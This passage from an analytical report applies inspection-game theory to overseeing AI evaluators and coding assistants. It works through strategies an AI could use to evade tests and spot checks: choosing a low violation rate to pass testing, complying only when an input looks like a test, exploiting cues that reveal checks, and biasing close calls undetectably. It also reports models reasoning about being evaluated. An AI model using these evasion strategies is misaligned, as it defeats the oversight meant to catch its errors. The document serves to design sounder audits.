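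The experiment has other limits. Each method had a single training run from one random seed, so luck may account for part of the difference. Answers could be checked by running a program, which is not possible in most fields where evaluators work. The results were also mixed on 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 57 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the solver trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. Its overall score, which gives some credit for declining and a heavy penalty for undetected errors, was lower than the untrained model's because it declined too often.

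### Reviewing what the auditor lets through

An appendix to the same paper proposes a remedy for silent auditors. Every flagged answer goes to a judge, which may be a person or a more resource-intensive procedure, and each unflagged answer goes to the judge with a fixed probability. This random selection happens after the answer and the auditor's decision whether to flag it are final, and neither model sees the selection. If the judge finds an error that the auditor did not flag, both models can lose reward.

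Suppose the auditor flags 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, and the judge condemns 90 per cent of the wrong answers it sees and 10 per cent of the right ones. If the judge also reviews 5 per cent of unflagged answers, it sees 62 per cent of all wrong answers. It condemns 56 per cent of all wrong answers and 1.5 per cent of all right ones. The difference is about 54 percentage points, so training discourages wrong answers if D is more than about 1.8 times G.

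If the auditor stops flagging anything, only the random review remains. The difference falls to 4 points, so D has to be more than 25 times G. Random review therefore provides some deterrence whatever the auditor does, but it is enough on its own only if the penalty is severe. It also gives the auditor a reason to work, because a review may catch what the auditor failed to flag.

The proposal makes it harder to estimate how good the answers are overall. The developer has to count each reviewed but unflagged answer 20 times, because it also stands for 19 others that nobody reviewed, so a few unlucky draws can distort the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they point out that its equilibrium still has to be worked out.

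### When a test looks exactly like real use

A developer may also want to test an evaluator before using it. Kovařík and colleagues analyse such a test for a coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code, and the same reasoning applies to an evaluator that might give false verdicts. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests. If the company finds no violation, it uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks.

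Suppose the tests are so realistic that the AI cannot tell them from real tasks, and that it carries no memory from one task to the next. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. A player who cannot tell which of its decisions it is facing has to treat them all alike, so the AI can only choose one probability v of violating and apply it everywhere. If each violation in real use is worth 1 to it, and both complying and being rejected are worth 0, its expected gain is

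(1 − v)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000v.

This is highest when v is 1/1,001. The AI then has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, after which it commits ten violations on average.

A clean test record is much weaker evidence that an AI is not malicious if malicious AIs choose their violation rate, v, strategically. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is malicious. If malicious AIs violated on 1 per cent of tasks regardless of the consequences, 1,000 clean tests would lower that probability to less than 1 in 20,000. If they instead choose v strategically, the same record lowers it only to 27 per cent.

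More tests would not raise the chance of catching the AI. With 10,000 tests, it lowers v to about 1 in 10,000 and again passes 37 per cent of the time, but it commits only one violation on average. The extra tests reduce violations only by deterring them, as a committed inspector's inspections do.

In practice, tests rarely match real use perfectly. In a second model, an input occasionally contains a sign that can appear only in a test, or one that can appear only in real use. The AI complies when it sees a sign of a test and violates when it sees a sign of real use. The remaining question is what it does when it sees neither.

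If one real task in a hundred is unmistakably real and no test is recognizable as a test, the AI's best plan is to comply unless it is certain a task is real. It then passes every test and still violates about 100 times without any risk. With these payoffs, this plan is best once about one real task in 1,000 is unmistakable, and adding tests would not expose it.

More tests do help in the reverse case, where nine tests in ten are recognisable and real tasks never are. An ambiguous input is then the best opportunity the AI will get. The AI violates on about 1 per cent of these inputs, as it would if the company had run only 100 tests, and if it passes the tests it commits about 100 violations.

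Kovařík and colleagues take the second model from earlier work on imperfect recall. That work also includes the evaluator's payoffs, and other work they cite adds the cost of testing. They hope to borrow from a branch of economics that studies how a designer can influence players by choosing the order of moves and what each player learns. The existing results in that branch assume that players remember their past moves, so they do not yet cover a tested AI that forgets.

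### How a cue weakens a check rate

A feature that only partly reveals which items will be checked can still weaken deterrence. Suppose an inspector checks 10 per cent of an evaluator's verdicts and the deterrence threshold is 5 per cent, so the rate looks twice as high as necessary. But some feature, perhaps an unusually tidy layout, appears in 80 per cent of checked items and 10 per cent of unchecked ones. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 items.

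| | Checked | Unchecked | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Cue absent | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

An evaluator that uses the cue will be careful with the 170 items that have it and careless with the other 830. If careful verdicts are wrong 5 per cent of the time and careless ones 40 per cent, as in the earlier spot-check example, the inspector's checks show an error rate of 12 per cent, while the true rate is 34 per cent.

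To restore a 5 per cent chance of a check when the cue is absent, the inspector would have to check 19 per cent of all items. Alternatively, it could keep checking 10 per cent and reduce the share of checked items that carry the cue from 80 to 57 per cent.

This problem mainly affects tests and planted errors, because someone has to construct them. If the inspector draws a spot check at random from real work after the verdict is final, as in the hidden review, nothing in the item marks it as a check. If the draw isn't uniform, the item's features can again show that a check is more likely. For example, an inspector who has trusted answers only for short documents will check only short documents, and an evaluator can learn that.

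### Can current models tell?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by showing a model transcripts from both evaluations and ordinary use and asking which are which. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

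In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts and found scores of up to 0.83, or up to 0.95 on tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. Developers have since released stronger models, which will probably score higher still.

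The cue in the example above would score 0.85, so it is no more informative than what these models already pick up. But cues with the same score can leave different amounts of deterrence. A cue that appears in every checked item and 30 per cent of unchecked ones scores 0.85, and when it is absent the evaluator knows there will be no check. A cue that appears in 70 per cent of checked items and never in unchecked ones also scores 0.85, but when it is absent the chance of a check is 3.2 per cent.

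The measurements also depend on method. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and that a poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. More importantly, they tested whether models could spot a test when asked directly. Models may not think about it unprompted, and the study did not examine whether they act on what they recognise.

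Other evidence they cite suggests that some models do reason about whether they are being tested. In one set of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the share of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In several experiments, altering the internal activity associated with test awareness changed how safely the models behaved. All of this evidence comes from staged evaluations. It shows that a model could tell a planted test from real work, but not how well one could predict a random spot check.

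### Where to send the reviewers

An organisation with few reviewers also has to decide which of an AI system's tasks to examine. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose treating this choice as a security game like those used for airport patrols, but they report no experiments. The targets are fields such as medicine, law and coding, the guards are human experts or weaker models, and the attacker may be a malicious person or a stand-in for the worst case.

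The best way to allocate reviews depends on whether errors are accidental or placed by an adversary. Suppose a wrong answer does 10 units of harm in medicine, 6 in law and 2 in coding. Suppose also that 1 per cent of medical and legal answers are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of coding answers, and that the organisation can review one answer in three. If the errors are accidents, a review prevents an average of 0.1 units of harm in medicine, 0.06 in law and 0.2 in coding, so every review should go to coding. If an adversary decides where to place an error, the organisation should review 62.5 per cent of medical answers, 37.5 per cent of legal answers and no coding answers.

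Kim and colleagues want reviewers to guard against rare disasters rather than the average error, which favours the second plan. But if a model's weights are fixed, its errors do not shift to unreviewed fields, so the second plan wastes most of the reviewers' effort. The errors may shift if the developer keeps training the model on the reviewers' findings, because that training does not penalise errors in unreviewed fields. A sensible organisation would begin with something close to the first plan and keep some random reviews in every field to see whether the errors shift.

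The same paper suggests auditing the people who supply training data. It cites evidence that about 250 corrupted documents can be enough to tamper with a model, however large the training set. So few documents are hard to find by sampling. Under the safeguards formula, an inspector who wants a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250 must read about 9,200 documents in a set of one million, and about 917,000 in a set of 100 million. A bomb also needs a fixed amount of plutonium, but nuclear inspectors search stores of limited size, whereas training sets keep growing.

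### When the developer is the inspectee

An AI system's developer may have its own reasons to mislead an inspector. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a regulated firm that reports a performance figure every six months for six years. An auditor verifies some of the 12 reports and objects if the reported figure differs from the true one by more than sampling error would explain.

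One simulated firm knows the audit dates. It reports honestly on those dates and adds five percentage points at other times, so no audit policy catches it. Auditing more often after a suspicious report does not help, because the firm never gives the auditor one.

When the auditor instead draws four of the 12 dates at random and keeps them private, in all 30 runs it catches a firm that always exaggerates. It also always catches a firm that guesses four dates and is honest only on those. This is expected, since that firm escapes only if it guesses all four dates correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. A firm that exaggerated only once in the six years would escape two times in three, but the benchmark does not include one.

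Another simulated firm also defeats secrecy, by basing its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This raises the difference the auditor must tolerate from about 3 to nearly 10 percentage points, so a five-point exaggeration passes every audit. Requiring a minimum sample exposes the firm at the first audit. Burnat and Davidson specified no payoffs and observed no real companies, so their results show which tricks defeat which audits, but not how often anyone would try them.

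### Copies, shared errors and unknown payoffs

Most of the earlier models assume that evaluators are separate, that their mistakes are independent, and that the inspector knows their payoffs. AI evaluators can violate all of these assumptions, and the effects differ by result.

| Earlier result | If the evaluators are identical copies | If checkers share their errors | If payoffs are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
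| Deterrence threshold | Easier to reach if one catch counts against every copy | Rises | Nobody can calculate it |
| Heavier penalties reduce inspection, not violations | Holds for a trained auditor | Holds, but more violations go unseen | Holds if both sides learn from their rewards |
| A visible inspection budget runs out | No longer a problem if copies keep no record of past checks | Unchanged | Holds |
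| Announcing a rate in advance | Works only on models that take account of it | Unchanged | Needs a wide margin |
| Secret dates shorten detection time | Holds | Weaker, as every visit may miss the same fault | Holds |
| Sampling for the smallest useful violation | Holds | Fails for faults the checker cannot see | Holds |
| Paying evaluators to agree | Fails | Fails | Payments are hard to set |
| Setting two supervisors against each other | Fails | Weakened | Rewards are hard to set |
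| Planted errors | If one copy can recognise them, all can | Miss the faults nobody thinks to plant | Penalty is hard to set |

An inspector learns more from each check when the graders are all copies of one model. If a thousand people grade essays, checking one person's work reveals little about the others. But suppose a single model grades all the essays and is careless with 5 per cent of them. If a check always exposes carelessness, 100 checks have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one case, and the finding applies to every copy. The inspector can then withdraw the model everywhere, which is a far heavier sanction than dismissing one grader, though an organisation that depends on the model for all its grading may hesitate to do so.

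A model that starts each item with no memory of earlier ones cannot count the inspector's visits as Dresher's inspectee does, so one check in every four periods, at a random time, is enough in the running example. This advantage disappears if the model keeps notes between items.

An inspector who relies on rivalry between evaluators gains nothing from using copies of the same model. Copies given the same evidence will usually report the same thing, whether it is true or false, so the risk that one will expose the other no longer deters two corruptible supervisors if they are copies. Rewarding evaluators for agreement fails for the same reason.

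Even different models may make the same mistakes, so adding a second auditor may not reduce how often inspections are needed. In the running example, an auditor that catches half of all violations has to inspect with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. If two auditors each catch half and err independently, together they catch three-quarters, and the required probability is 0.27. If they miss the same violations, the required probability stays at 0.4.

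Trusted answers that come from a related model create a similar problem. If that model shares half of the evaluator's mistakes, the spot-check rate in the earlier example has to rise from 14 to 29 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues discuss using several auditors only in general terms, and in their main experiment the solver and the auditor started from the same model. Kim and colleagues note that nobody yet has a common way to model the different errors of people, weaker AI models and automated tests.

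Unknown payoffs are most damaging to calculations of deterrence. In training, the developer chooses the penalty but can only guess at G, which depends on earlier training and may change from week to week. If the model reasons about its situation, the developer also doesn't know what withdrawal is worth to the model.

In the test with 1,000 indistinguishable tasks, the AI's best plan can depend on differences in its payoffs that are too small for any developer to measure. That example assumed that complying in real use was worth nothing to the AI. If complying is instead worth just over a thousandth as much as a violation, the AI's best plan is never to violate. If complying is slightly worse for it than being rejected, at −0.01, it violates on 1.1 per cent of tasks and passes the tests only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

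An inspector doesn't need to know the payoffs if it plans for the violation that is hardest to detect, as nuclear inspectors do, but it does need to know what violations are possible. Kovařík and colleagues add to their model a violation that the inspector cannot distinguish from compliance, and that gains the AI less than an open violation but more than complying. The AI then never complies, because the hidden violation is always better and carries no risk. An AI evaluator might commit such a violation by deciding every close call in favour of the same party. Each verdict would be defensible, so spot checks of single verdicts would find nothing wrong. The inspector would have to look at the evaluator's close calls together and compare them with those of someone it trusts.
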